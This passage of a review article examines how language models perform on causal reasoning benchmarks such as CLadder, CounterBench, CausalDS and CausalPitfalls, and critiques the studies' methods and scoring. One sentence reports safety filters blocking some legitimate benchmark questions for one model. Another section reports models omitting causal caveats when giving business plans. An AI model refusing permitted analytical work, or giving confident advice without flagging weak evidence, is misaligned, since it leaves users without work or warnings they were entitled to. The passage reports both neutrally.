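Clarke and colleagues also removed information from the questions that a solver should need. They deleted the opening statement that no unmentioned factors exist, then the description of the graph, then both. The accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them, accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. They argue that a model doing formal causal inference should have dropped to 50%, so these models are probably doing something else.

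The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the questions don't need the graph. Nearly a quarter ask for an overall probability or a correlation, which only involve association. In others, a reader can infer the graph from the rest of the question. The vaccination question gives separate death rates for vulnerable and strong people, and common sense suggests that vulnerability comes before vaccination. A statistician without the graph would probably adjust for vulnerability and get the right answer. We would therefore expect small losses both from a model that ignores the graph and from one that fills gaps with sensible assumptions.

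When only one number is missing, guessing can succeed more than 50% of the time. Suppose the answer depends on which of two probabilities is larger, and we can see only one of them, 0.8. The sensible guess is that the other is smaller. Similarly, if the number we see is below 0.5, we should guess that the other is larger. If both numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this strategy succeeds 75% of the time on average.

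Deleting all the numbers rules out that strategy, but not others. A model can still use what it already knows about causes, such as that vaccines prevent deaths, and the collider questions never required numbers. Clarke and colleagues also found that many of CLadder's stories fix the direction of the effect in advance, so recognising the story is often enough to answer the question. A careful person would reply that the question no longer had an answer, but someone who had to say yes or no would guess in much the same way.

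The deletions therefore show that models can pass, or nearly pass, CLadder without formal causal inference, but not that they are incapable of it. A better test would change the graph instead of deleting it. In the hospital example, the same table of patients supports opposite answers depending on whether severity comes before or after treatment. A model that gave the same answer under both graphs would not be using the graphs, and a model that only compared the stated numbers could not get both questions right.

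Clarke and colleagues got their most striking results by deleting single words. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost always failed after they removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time, but almost 100% of the time after they deleted any one of several unimportant words. However, these questions ask only for an overall probability, which is a weighted average with no causal content. GPT-5.2 also appears to have answered them without reasoning first, and on questions of this type it scores 75% without reasoning and 99% with it. The experiment is good evidence that answers given without reasoning are unreliable, but it provides little evidence about causal reasoning in particular.

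### The conflicting scores on CounterBench

A model that had learned formal causal inference should also do well on a similar test from another source, so Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 generated counterfactual questions about invented events connected by rules, and the answer to exactly half of them is yes. Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference took four hours to answer 200 of the questions and averaged 97.75%.

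In one question, Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. Plog happens when Druk does not, and Plog causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk is enough to cause Zimb, which causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. Would Wrox still have happened if neither Nuv nor Splee had happened? The answer is yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. Chen and colleagues print an example in which a model using CausalCoT extracts the right events but overlooks the word "not", concludes that Plog doesn't occur either, and answers no.

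Clarke and colleagues found that commercial models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, no better than guessing. Yet Dai and colleagues reported 67.6% for Qwen3-4B, an open model with only 4 billion parameters. The table compares results for models that appear in more than one paper or are relevant to this disagreement.

| Model | Tested by | Conditions | Score |
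|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chen and colleagues | Standard prompt | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | Clarke and colleagues | One-word answer | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o | Chen and colleagues | CausalCoT | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | Chen and colleagues | CoIn | 89.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Clarke and colleagues | Probably one-word answer | 50.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Dai and colleagues | Probably free to write out steps | 58.2% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Clarke and colleagues | Probably one-word answer | 50.4% |
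| OLMo-3.1-32B | Dai and colleagues | Probably free to write out steps | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Clarke and colleagues | Reasoning, then one-word answer | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Clarke and colleagues | Reasoning, then one-word answer | 52.1% |

The prompt explains GPT-4o's low score. Clarke and colleagues asked for a single word. Chen and colleagues' standard prompt gave no guidance on method, and the versions they print ask for "Yes" or "No" first and an explanation afterwards. Both prompts made the model answer before writing out any reasoning, and the two scores are almost the same. With CausalCoT, GPT-4o got three quarters of the questions right. It did better still with CoIn, which uses worked examples to guide the model through abduction, action and prediction. CoIn then has the model check each result against the rules.

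The prompt probably also explains much of the difference for the two OLMo models. Dai and colleagues turned off the Qwen models' separate thinking mode, but a model can still write out its steps in its answer, and the answers quoted in the paper do contain such steps.

The prompt does not explain why GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on CounterBench with reasoning switched on, because its one-word limit applies only to the printed answer. CounterBench consists of counterfactuals with exact rules, and the same two models answered about 94% and 93% of questions of that kind correctly on CLadder.

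A scrambled answer key is an unlikely explanation. No model could have scored well against one, but a random forest that Clarke and colleagues trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on CounterBench, and a fine-tuned OLMo-3.1-32B scored 71.5%. The models may instead have given nearly the same answer to every question, which would produce a score close to 50%. Chen and colleagues saw GPT-4o mini do this on four of the five question types.

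A model's answer to a causal question could depend on how it interprets unclear rules. In an example that Dai and colleagues criticise, Blaf causes Ziklo, either Ziklo or Blaf causes Trune, Trune causes Vork, and Vork causes Lumbo. The model is told that Trune occurred and asked whether Lumbo would have occurred without Ziklo. If only Blaf can cause Ziklo, then Blaf must have occurred. It would have caused Trune even without Ziklo, so the answer is yes. But if Ziklo can also occur without Blaf, then Blaf may not have occurred. The question then has no definite answer, and a cautious model might say no.

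The two papers may not have used identical questions, either. Dai and colleagues combined two subsets, called V1 and V2, while Clarke and colleagues label their results "CounterBench Alpha". Resolving the conflict between the published scores would take the reasoning models' individual answers, or a new run in which the models could write out their work. Until then, the low scores are weak evidence that success on CLadder does not carry over to other tests.

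However, a high score on CounterBench would not settle whether a model can reason causally. Surface features also predict many of its answers, since the random forest scored 79.1%, higher than Qwen3-4B. It is unclear why the forest did so well, because similar features were useless on CLadder's counterfactuals with exact rules.

### Correct answers that scoring marks wrong

Mistakes in the tests can also make models look worse than they are. Dai and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen CLadder questions and found problems in eight. Two lacked necessary information, five were ambiguous and one had the wrong answer. With a sample this small, the true share of faulty questions could be from about 8% to 29%.

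In their example of a wrong answer in the key, zuph has a probability of 52%, and uvzi has a probability of 58% with zuph and 23% without it. The question is whether uvzi is more likely than not. Its overall probability is 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23 = 0.41, so the correct answer is no, but the answer key lists yes. Another question is ambiguous because a captain who "negatively affects" a prisoner could be raising or lowering the prisoner's chance of death.

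Eight may be slightly too high, because one of the questions that Dai and colleagues give as an example of missing information can be answered. In this example, jyka affects kwox only through yupt, and kwox has a probability of 3% with or without jyka. The question is whether jyka makes kwox more likely through yupt. Dai and colleagues object that the text states no probabilities for yupt, but the answer doesn't depend on them. Since yupt is the only route, the effect through it is the whole effect, which is zero, so the key's answer of "no" is correct.

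Faulty questions can't be lowering the newest models' scores by much, because these models already agree with the answer key about 94% of the time. If 16% of the questions were faulty and a perfect reasoner could only guess at those, it would score 92%. GPT-5.5 scores higher than that, which suggests that most of the ambiguous questions have an obvious intended reading, or that the model has learned the test's conventions.

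Scoring errors matter more when a model has to write a formula instead of answering yes or no. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same causal quantity can be written in many ways. In one of the paper's graphs, P(F | do(A), do(B), do(C), D) equals P(F | do(B)), because A and C have no effect on F, and D carries no further information about F once B is set. A scorer that compares the text of the two formulas would mark the longer one wrong.

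Their program, DoVerifier, uses Pearl's do-calculus, three rules for rewriting such formulas. When the graph meets certain conditions, the rules let us drop an observation, treat an action as an observation, or drop an action. The program keeps applying permitted rewrites until it turns the model's formula into the reference formula or has no more to try. On formulas that models wrote for CLadder questions, this raised the measured accuracy of Mistral-7B from 58% to 94% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 57% to 73%. Two models trained to follow instructions gained only two and four percentage points. These results suggest that some models can express a causal question correctly more often than text matching indicates. However, He and colleagues tested only small open models, and their correction doesn't affect CLadder's yes/no scores.

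Some questions also have several correct answers. If any one of three variables is enough to block the back-door paths, and adding the others does no harm, then seven different sets are valid for adjustment. If the answer key lists only one, correct answers naming the other six will be marked wrong. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, studied questions like this from a test called CLEAR, using a program that checks each answer against the graph. In one group of questions, 11 of the 21 valid answers the program selected differed from the key.

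The same problem affects the common practice of asking a model several times and keeping its most frequent answer. Suppose a model gives a valid answer 60% of the time, split evenly among four different sets, and the same invalid answer the other 40% of the time. Each valid set gets 15% of the votes, so the invalid answer is kept. Vaidya and colleagues collected groups of eight answers from various open models. In 39% of the groups that contained at least one valid answer, an invalid answer was the most common.

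### The newest models tested

The newest model with results on CLadder and CounterBench is GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation before GPT-6. With reasoning, it scored 1.2 points lower than GPT-5.5 on CLadder, and the collider questions account for nearly all of the difference. The newest results for other companies' recent models are from WhatIfBench, the test of open-ended counterfactuals, which Wang and colleagues ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

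CLadder is unlikely to reveal much about later models, since the best scores already match the human score. Clarke and colleagues recommend that designers of future tests keep the question generator private, or at least report how well a simple model scores after training on the public questions. For CLadder, that would mean reporting the random forest's 87% alongside GPT-5.5's 95%.

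## How do models fare with real data and experiments?

CLadder and CounterBench give the solver the probabilities or rules it needs, but an analyst has to work from data. Researchers mostly test whether models can do this by giving them simulated data, where the true effect is known, or by letting them run experiments in a simulated world.

### Common statistical traps

Drownings rise with ice cream sales because hot weather increases both. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CausalPitfalls, a test of 15 such traps with five simulated datasets for each. Ten models either answered directly from the raw data or wrote code and interpreted its output. GPT-4o marked the answers against a detailed scheme, and its marks differed from those given by doctoral students in statistics by an average of 11% of the maximum. The table shows the percentage of marks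 that two OpenAI models from 2025 received for each kind of trap.

| Kind of trap | Example | GPT-4.1, direct | GPT-4.1, code | o4-mini, direct | o4-mini, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding and selection | Missing a case of Simpson's paradox | 17 | 47 | 41 | 62 |
| Interventions | Treating ordinary records like a trial | 34 | 43 | 45 | 52 |
| Counterfactuals | Mispredicting an outcome without the treatment | 7 | 12 | 19 | 17 |
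| Mediation | Overlooking a confounder of an intermediate step | 53 | 49 | 58 | 50 |
| Causal discovery | Getting the direction of an arrow wrong | 16 | 24 | 37 | 27 |
| Generalisation | Assuming that an effect holds in another population | 24 | 49 | 44 | 51 |
| Average | | 25 | 37 | 41 | 43 |

Few people could work out recovery rates by reading several hundred rows, so the direct scores partly measure arithmetic. Code helped most with confounding and generalisation, where much of the solution is calculating the effect separately for different groups. It helped little with counterfactuals, and o4-mini scored lower on mediation and causal discovery when it used code. Some small models did worse overall with code. Mistral-7B fell from 14% to 8%, largely because its programs often failed to run.

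Du and colleagues asked each question in five versions with fewer and fewer hints. In the easiest version of the Simpson's paradox question, they named the confounder and told the model to adjust for it, while in the hardest they asked only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Across all the traps, GPT-4.1 with code scored 58% on the easiest versions and 20% on the hardest. The model could often carry out an adjustment that it didn't make without a hint. Part of the drop may come from the marking, because a short answer to the hardest version can leave out things that the easiest version requests.

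Researchers also asked models whether real records of research funding in the Netherlands, where women's applications had succeeded less often than men's overall, showed a bias in favour of men. Some models took the overall gap as proof of bias. Others attributed it to Simpson's paradox, assuming that women applied more often in fields where most applications failed. The records support neither answer. Women did not apply disproportionately in the more competitive fields, and after correcting for the number of fields compared, no single field had a gap too large to be chance. The data therefore don't establish bias, but they don't rule it out either.

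In another experiment, simulated data showed a drink either improving or damaging health, and the drink was named either HealthPlus or UltraSugar. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash classified HealthPlus as beneficial and UltraSugar as harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified the drink as beneficial in all four cases, so each model was right in two of them.

### Deciding whether the data can answer the question

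*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests models on an analyst's job, including recognising when the data can't answer a causal question. Its program builds an SCM, generates data from it and has a language model write a story that describes the graph. The program often replaces important variables with several noisy measurements. The tested model reads the story, analyses the data with code and answers with a number, a range, a list of variables or a statement that the data can't settle the question.

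In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigating their fields. Whether they irrigate depends on the subsidy and on how easily water passes through the subsoil. The subsoil, which nobody has measured, also affects erosion. The question is how much irrigation increases erosion.

The subsoil is a confounder that we can't adjust for. The subsidy is an instrument, meaning that it affects irrigation and can affect erosion only through irrigation. Comparing fields with high and low subsidies is informative, but estimating the average effect for all fields requires a further assumption, such as that irrigation erodes every field equally. The graph contains no such assumption, so the correct answer is to decline to give a number. Economists often make such assumptions, and a model that gives a number may be following their practice, but it should state the assumption.

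We can sometimes estimate a causal effect despite a hidden confounder. Suppose an unmeasured gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, which the gene doesn't affect directly. We can then measure how smoking affects tar and how tar affects cancer among people with the same smoking habits, and combine the two. This is called front-door adjustment.

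Models often confuse the two situations. On the harder of two exams, the twelve models' pass rates ranged from 30% to 100% for graphs with an instrument, where models that failed usually claimed an answer. For front-door graphs, pass rates ranged from 4% to 87% and averaged 41%, and models that failed usually declined to answer. The models averaged 95% on graphs with an ordinary, measured confounder, so GPT-4's difficulty with choosing adjustment variables has largely disappeared in newer models, at least when a story describes the graph.

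The table gives results for eight of the models. "Answers" is the percentage correct among questions with a fixed set of possible answers that the model rightly attempted. "Declining" covers the questions that the data can't settle and any that the model wrongly declined. "Error" is the typical error on numerical tasks relative to the size of the quantity, and lower is better.

| Model | Answers, realistic exam | Answers, hard exam | Declining, realistic | Declining, hard | Error, realistic | Error, hard |
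|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 78% | 96% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 87% | 52% | 84% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| GLM 5.3 | 96% | 82% | 46% | 67% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 85% | 48% | 83% | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 88% | 59% | 48% | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 79% | 60% | 57% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 64% | 73% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.44 |
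| Gemma 4 26B | 89% | 70% | 29% | 35% | 0.27 | 1.02 |

The realistic "declining" figures are based on about 16 questions, each attempted three times, so small differences mean little. Safety filters also blocked some of the realistic questions given to Claude Fable 5.1, which lowered its scores on that set.

A model can have one of these abilities without the other because they depend on different information. Whether the data can answer a question depends on the graph described in the story, while the accuracy of an estimate depends on how well the model handles the measurements. On the hard exam, typical errors were five to fifteen times as large with the most severe measurement noise as with the mildest, but pass rates changed by less than 20 percentage points and in no consistent direction.

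Models also had trouble stating their uncertainty. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but every model's intervals did so less often. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow. GPT-6 Astra came first overall on the realistic exam but fourth on the hard one, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, mainly because its intervals were too narrow.

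The form of the question also matters, because models that can often recognise an unanswerable question may still answer it when the task seems to call for an answer. When Leban and colleagues asked whether and how an effect could be determined, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly declined in 87% of the realistic cases where it could not. When asked for the effect itself, they declined in only 11% and 8% of such cases. There were few questions, but the hard exam shows a similar gap.

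### Causal caution in business advice

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) studies this tendency in business advice. Each of six scenarios describes a correlation between adopting AI and some improvement at work, but none justifies a causal conclusion. In one, companies that adopt AI agents hold fewer meetings, but they may have adopted the agents because they were already trying to cut meetings.

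Okumura presented each scenario in two ways. The academic prompt asked the model to examine the data in terms of causal relationships. The practical prompt asked what management should do, in a form suitable for a meeting. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation. Each model answered every prompt ten times.

| Model | Cautious, academic | Cautious, practical | Practical, after a reminder |
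|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The reminder was one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." It mentioned no particular problem, so the models had to find the confounders and other explanations themselves. Okumura ran this test in new conversations, where the initial rates of caution were again between 7% and 18%.

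Nearly all the cautious responses in the practical condition came from one scenario, which asked how the company should judge the evidence. The other five scenarios asked for a plan or a way to present one, and only one of their 200 responses was cautious. Because only one scenario asked about judging evidence, its subject could also explain the difference.

Okumura attributes the loss of caution to training that rewards helpfulness. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and its academic prompt differs from the practical one both in tone and in explicitly asking about causation. The safer conclusion is that these models can identify causal problems but seldom mention them without being asked when someone wants a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the responses and was also one of the models tested. Okumura agreed with its scores on 90% of a sample of 50 responses, but all 50 were Opus 4.7's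 own answers to practical prompts.

### Choosing experiments

Experiments can settle questions that observational data leave open, if the experimenter chooses informative ones. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared adults with six models on a simple task that involved choosing experiments. Two of four objects can switch on a machine, and the rule is either that one of them is enough or that both are needed. Participants could test any combinations they liked, then had to identify the two objects and the rule.

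The "any" rule is easier because testing one object alone shows whether it switches on the machine. Under the "all" rule, no object works alone, and a combination that works may include objects the machine doesn't need. One efficient method takes five tests: place all four objects on the machine, then leave out each in turn. If the machine stays off only when either of two objects is missing, it needs both.

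| | Fully correct, "any" rule | Fully correct, "all" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which model agents reliably inferred "any" rules but failed on "all" rules. Most of the models here show the same weakness, but GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both kinds of rule. In successful attempts at the "all" rule, GPT-5 used an average of 10.4 tests and adults 11.2, about twice as many as the five-test method needs. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models remained below the "top" humans, but no model could have beaten that group because they defined it as people with perfect scores.

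Choosing the tests themselves helped people identify the right objects. Under the "all" rule, adults who ran their own tests were right 69% of the time, compared with 45% for those who only watched another person's tests.

The machine has only 32 possible explanations, counting every set of objects under each rule, but scientists usually don't have a complete list of possibilities. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) test models in 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of motion. For instance, gravity may weaken unusually fast with distance, or invisible particles may pull on the visible ones. The model places particles, chooses their speeds and charges, and receives noisy records of their movement. After several rounds, it submits an explanation and a program that predicts new movements. It passes if the prediction error is below 10% and another model, Claude Opus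 4.6, scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% with five attempts at each. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%, and no other model passed more than 5% on a single attempt. The top two models did better when they chose their own experiments than when a program chose them at random, but this made little difference for the open models.

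GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but its pass rate stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, even though its prediction error kept falling. Wiemann and colleagues think it settles on a law early and then adjusts the numbers. A flexible formula can fit the movements without representing what produces them, just as a forecast of floss sales can be accurate without showing the effect of changing the price of toothpaste.

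Most of the worlds where even the best models failed had hidden structure, such as unseen particles or extra dimensions. Overlooking an unseen particle is like overlooking an unmeasured confounder, because in both cases something unrecorded affects the data. But finding the laws of these worlds also takes physics and curve-fitting, so the failures are not purely failures of causal reasoning.

### Does ordinary training impose a ceiling?

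In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue that some failures are unavoidable. They claim to prove that neither supervised fine-tuning, nor training on preferred answers, nor worked examples in a prompt can make a model reliable at causal discovery on large graphs.

The proof treats a model as a scoring rule. It turns each text into a list of features, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Let B limit the size of the weights and κ the size of the features. According to the proof, if two texts have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, their scores can differ by at most

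B × κ × √(2δ)

When B and κ both equal 1, a δ of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 0.2, while a δ of 0.0002 allows only 0.02. The list of correlations grows roughly with the square of the number of variables in the graph, but the part that distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one stays short. Roy and Parbhoo conclude that the two texts become more alike as the graph grows, and their scores converge.

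The inequality does not hold in general. Its measure of similarity ignores the overall magnitude of the features, so doubling every number in a list of features counts as no change, even though it can change the score greatly. The inequality does hold when both lists have the same magnitude, but even then it supports a much weaker conclusion. The proof assumes that training leaves the features almost unchanged, which researchers call the lazy regime. It doesn't cover models that learn new features, and Roy and Parbhoo leave open whether such learning would remove the obstacle. Even a small difference in scores can also favour the right answer. Finally, the argument isn't specific to causation. Changing one sign in a long calculation also barely changes the text while reversing the answer, yet models do well at mathematics, so the theorem can't explain why causal reasoning should lag behind.

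Their main example is also mistaken. They say that a chain, A → B → C, and a fork, A ← B → C, produce the same correlations but require opposite answers. But Corr2Cause judges each claim against every graph that fits the correlations, so identical premises always have the same answer.

Roy and Parbhoo's alternative, called A-CBO, moves the final decision out of the language model.

1. The model proposes up to eight candidate graphs, and a program gives them equal probability.
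2. The program finds the intervention whose result would best distinguish the candidates.
3. The model answers whether that intervention would change a particular variable, and the program takes the majority of three answers.
4. The program raises the probability of the graphs that agree with the answer and lowers that of the others.
5. The process repeats until one graph is clearly ahead, or for at most 20 rounds.

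In A-CBO, the language model predicts the result of each intervention, and no experiment is run. If the premises fit both a chain and a fork, they don't determine whether changing A would change C, and asking the model can't supply the missing fact. A-CBO's guarantee assumes that some intervention separates the true graph from each of the others, and that the model is right more than half the time, which is much of what the method is supposed to achieve.

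The guarantee is also too strong. For eight candidate graphs and a model that errs 1% of the time, the formula gives at least a 92% probability of finding the true graph in one round. But a single yes/no answer can only divide eight graphs into two groups. The proof incorrectly treats every question as if it separated the true graph from all the other candidates at once.

A-CBO still greatly improved results on Corr2Cause. GLM-5.1's F1 rose from 34 when it answered directly to 93 with A-CBO, slightly above the 92 of a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. Breaking the problem into small questions and having a program keep track of the answers evidently helps. But Roy and Parbhoo also cite work in which reasoning models did well after a single prompt told them to follow a standard causal discovery algorithm, which is evidence against a ceiling on how well models can do when they judge for themselves.

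The test on graphs with 7 to 24 variables is less informative because the correct answer to every question was "no", so a program that always output "no" would have scored 100%. A-CBO with GLM-5.1 scored 83%, compared with 52% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality*. They argue that language models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes, because a model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal graph relates each variable only to its direct causes. But the order in which a system produces words doesn't limit what it can work out, and people also explain causes one word at a time. The paper's practical proposal, which doesn't depend on this argument, is to use a language model to suggest where to search for a causal graph and a statistical score computed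 from the data to decide which arrows to keep.

### What tools leave to the model

Writing code makes up for most of the models' weakness in calculation. On CausalDS questions about only how strongly two variables were associated, the typical error was 0.001 for all twelve models. Code helps much less when the model has to choose the analysis, as the low scores on CausalPitfalls' hardest questions suggest.

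Causal software could take over some of those choices. Leban and colleagues computed CausalDS's answer key partly with DoWhy, a program that uses a causal graph to check whether observed data can determine an effect. The models they tested recovered the graph from the story almost perfectly, so an agent that wrote down the graph and ran such a program should avoid most of the mistakes about instruments and front-door adjustment.

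Unlike the stories in CausalDS, hospital records don't describe every causal arrow, so somebody has to decide whether severity came before treatment and whether an important variable is missing. The statistical scores that Wu and colleagues would rely on often can't settle these questions, since different graphs can fit the same data equally well. A real experiment can, but the model still has to choose what to change, what to measure and when to doubt its first explanation. It also has to tell the user when the evidence is weak, which models in Okumura's scenarios usually did only when explicitly asked.

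## What do models learn about causes from text?

Language models get most of their causal knowledge by learning to predict the next word of existing text. Prediction belongs to the lowest level of the ladder of causation, which covers associations, and Bareinboim and colleagues proved that associations alone almost always leave some questions about interventions unanswered. LLMs still correctly answer many such questions, such as whether giving up smoking lowers the risk of cancer, because text contains causal conclusions as well as records of what occurred together. A medical textbook, for example, gives conclusions that researchers drew from trials and experiments, and a model can learn to repeat them even if it couldn't have reached them itself.

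### The causal parrots argument

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that LLMs only repeat causal facts found in their training text. Their main example is that altitude affects temperature. Someone could learn this by measuring both in many places and analysing the numbers, or by reading it in Wikipedia. Both methods lead to the correct answer, but Zečević and colleagues count only the first as understanding, and LLMs learn in the second way.

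Zečević and colleagues give an example in which wealth is a confounder. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, probably because wealth increases both. Consumption figures and lists of prizewinners can't show whether eating more chocolate would produce more laureates, but an article can state that wealth explains the correlation. For a model that learns from text, that statement is part of the observed data. Zečević and colleagues call a structural causal model (SCM) a "meta SCM" if its observable variables are causal facts about another SCM.

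They conjecture that an LLM answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the answer and repeating it was the best way to reduce prediction errors. If so, LLMs should:

- do well on widely documented causes and badly on undocumented ones
- repeat false causal claims from their training text
- sometimes change their answers when the wording changes
- fail to derive causal facts that no text states.

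People who learned their facts by reading would also fit the first two predictions, so the last one matters most.

Zečević and colleagues' own tests give the conjecture mixed support. They took six small graphs with known arrows and asked models about every pair of variables in five wordings. GPT-3's graphs changed markedly with the wording, as their argument predicts, and GPT-4 did no better overall. On a graph about cancer, GPT-4's answers needed 7.4 corrections on average, whereas a graph with no arrows would have needed four. However, the scoring penalises some true answers. In the correct graph, smoking affects shortness of breath only through cancer, so a model that rightly says smoking causes shortness of breath adds an arrow that counts as a mistake.

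The tests with invented words count against the conjecture. Zečević and colleagues described causal chains linking made-up things named Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, then asked which caused which. GPT-4 got all six questions right, while GPT-3 got none right. GPT-4 can't have read about these things unless it had seen the test itself. Zečević and colleagues suspect it had seen two other sets of questions that they had published earlier.

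A model could give correct causal answers by reciting its training text, without inference. This doesn't show that a model can't learn inference, since training text also includes textbooks that explain methods such as backdoor adjustment. Even if "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C" is a common pattern in text, applying it to new cases is a simple form of reasoning, and more than recitation.

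### Naming the cause in a pair

Also in 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues published results that seemed to favour the opposite view. They gave GPT-4 the names of two variables and asked which one causes the other. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) reports that GPT-4 did far better than chance on several sets of pairs and outperformed all existing methods.

The Tübingen cause-effect pairs dataset has 108 pairs of variables, with measurements for each. Conventional methods infer the direction of cause from the measurements and ignore the variables' names. GPT-4 was given only the names, so it was solving a different problem. Anyone who knows that mountains are cold can tell from the names alone that altitude affects temperature, and not the reverse.

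High scores on these pairs are reasonable evidence of causal knowledge, but not of causal inference. Zečević and colleagues object that the scores mean little. They note that the set's creators don't guarantee all its answers, and they cite an odd pair, the week of a measurement and the protein content of cows' milk. But that pair is easy, because the protein content of milk can't affect which week it is.

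Memorisation could also have raised the scores. The pairs and their answers are on a public website, so GPT-4's training data may have included them, in which case its score could overstate even how much it knows about causes. If the training data included only the underlying facts, such as that air gets colder with height, GPT-4's knowledge would be real, but the test would still not require inference. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) covers 39 datasets and tasks and finds that a significant proportion of them have the same limitation, because a model can pass them by repeating causal facts from its training text.

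### Can prediction uncover causes that nobody stated?

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, gives a more optimistic account based on the method of difference, an old principle of experimental science. If two situations are alike except for one circumstance, and their outcomes differ, that circumstance made the difference. During training, a model processes many similar passages that differ in a few words, and it learns which words change what comes next and which don't. Pietsch argues that this parallels experimentation, and that with well-chosen training text, the structure the model learns matches causal relations in the world.

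Some evidence suggests that models can learn what this account requires. *Models with a Cause* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2026) reports that models trained on artificial sequences learned which items are independent of each other once others are known. Causal discovery methods rely on the same kind of information. The models learned which outcomes were more probable than others, though not the exact probabilities.

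Unlike an experimenter, who sets the circumstances, a model takes its text as written. "The barometer fell" and "the barometer rose" are followed by different weather in the next sentence, although barometers don't affect the weather. To learn that they don't, a model needs passages in which somebody tampers with a barometer or a writer explains how barometers work.

Some texts state the effects of interventions directly. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* gives the example of a textbook sentence saying that intervening on the middle of several linked oscillators decouples those at the ends. Writers who understand a mechanism describe it in ways that reflect its causal structure, so a model that imitates them picks up some of that structure. It is less clear whether a model can work out a causal relation that its training texts only imply.

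### Learning from invented events

Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, tested this with events that no model could have read about. They built a causal graph of 100 events, named event1, event2 and so on. They used it to generate 40,000 short texts describing which events came first, which happened in the same place, or what would have happened without a given event. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on these texts and tested which causal statements it assigned the highest probability to.

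In one experiment, the training texts described only the order of events and always mentioned the earlier event first, as in "event1 preceded event2". The model then preferred "event1 causes event2" to the reverse 93% of the time. But when the choice was between "event2 is caused by event1" and "event1 is caused by event2", it chose correctly only 2% of the time. When the training texts always mentioned the later event first, the pattern reversed, with scores of 0% on the first choice and 100% on the second.

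Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model infers causes from the order of mention, but their results seem to have a simpler explanation. The model favored whichever sentence put the two names in the familiar order, even if that sentence reversed cause and effect. Their scoring measured only the probability the model gave to the second event's number as the end of the sentence, so a model that had merely learned to predict "event2" after "event1" would produce these results.

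Larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, made the same mistake, but varying the training text helped. When a tenth of the sentences mentioned the events in the opposite order, the model relied much less on word order. The table shows how well the smallest model drew four kinds of conclusion after training on texts with the order fully mixed.

| What the text says | Expected conclusion | Correct | By chance |
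|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y did not cause X | 77% | 50% |
| X and Y happened in different places | Neither caused the other | 85% | 33% |
| Y would not have happened without X | X causes Y | 29% | 33% |
| Y would have happened without X | X does not cause Y | 54% | 50% |

The model could often rule causes out, but it couldn't identify a cause from a counterfactual, even though "Y would not have happened without X" nearly means that X caused Y. Increasing the model's size improved the results in the last row but not in the third.

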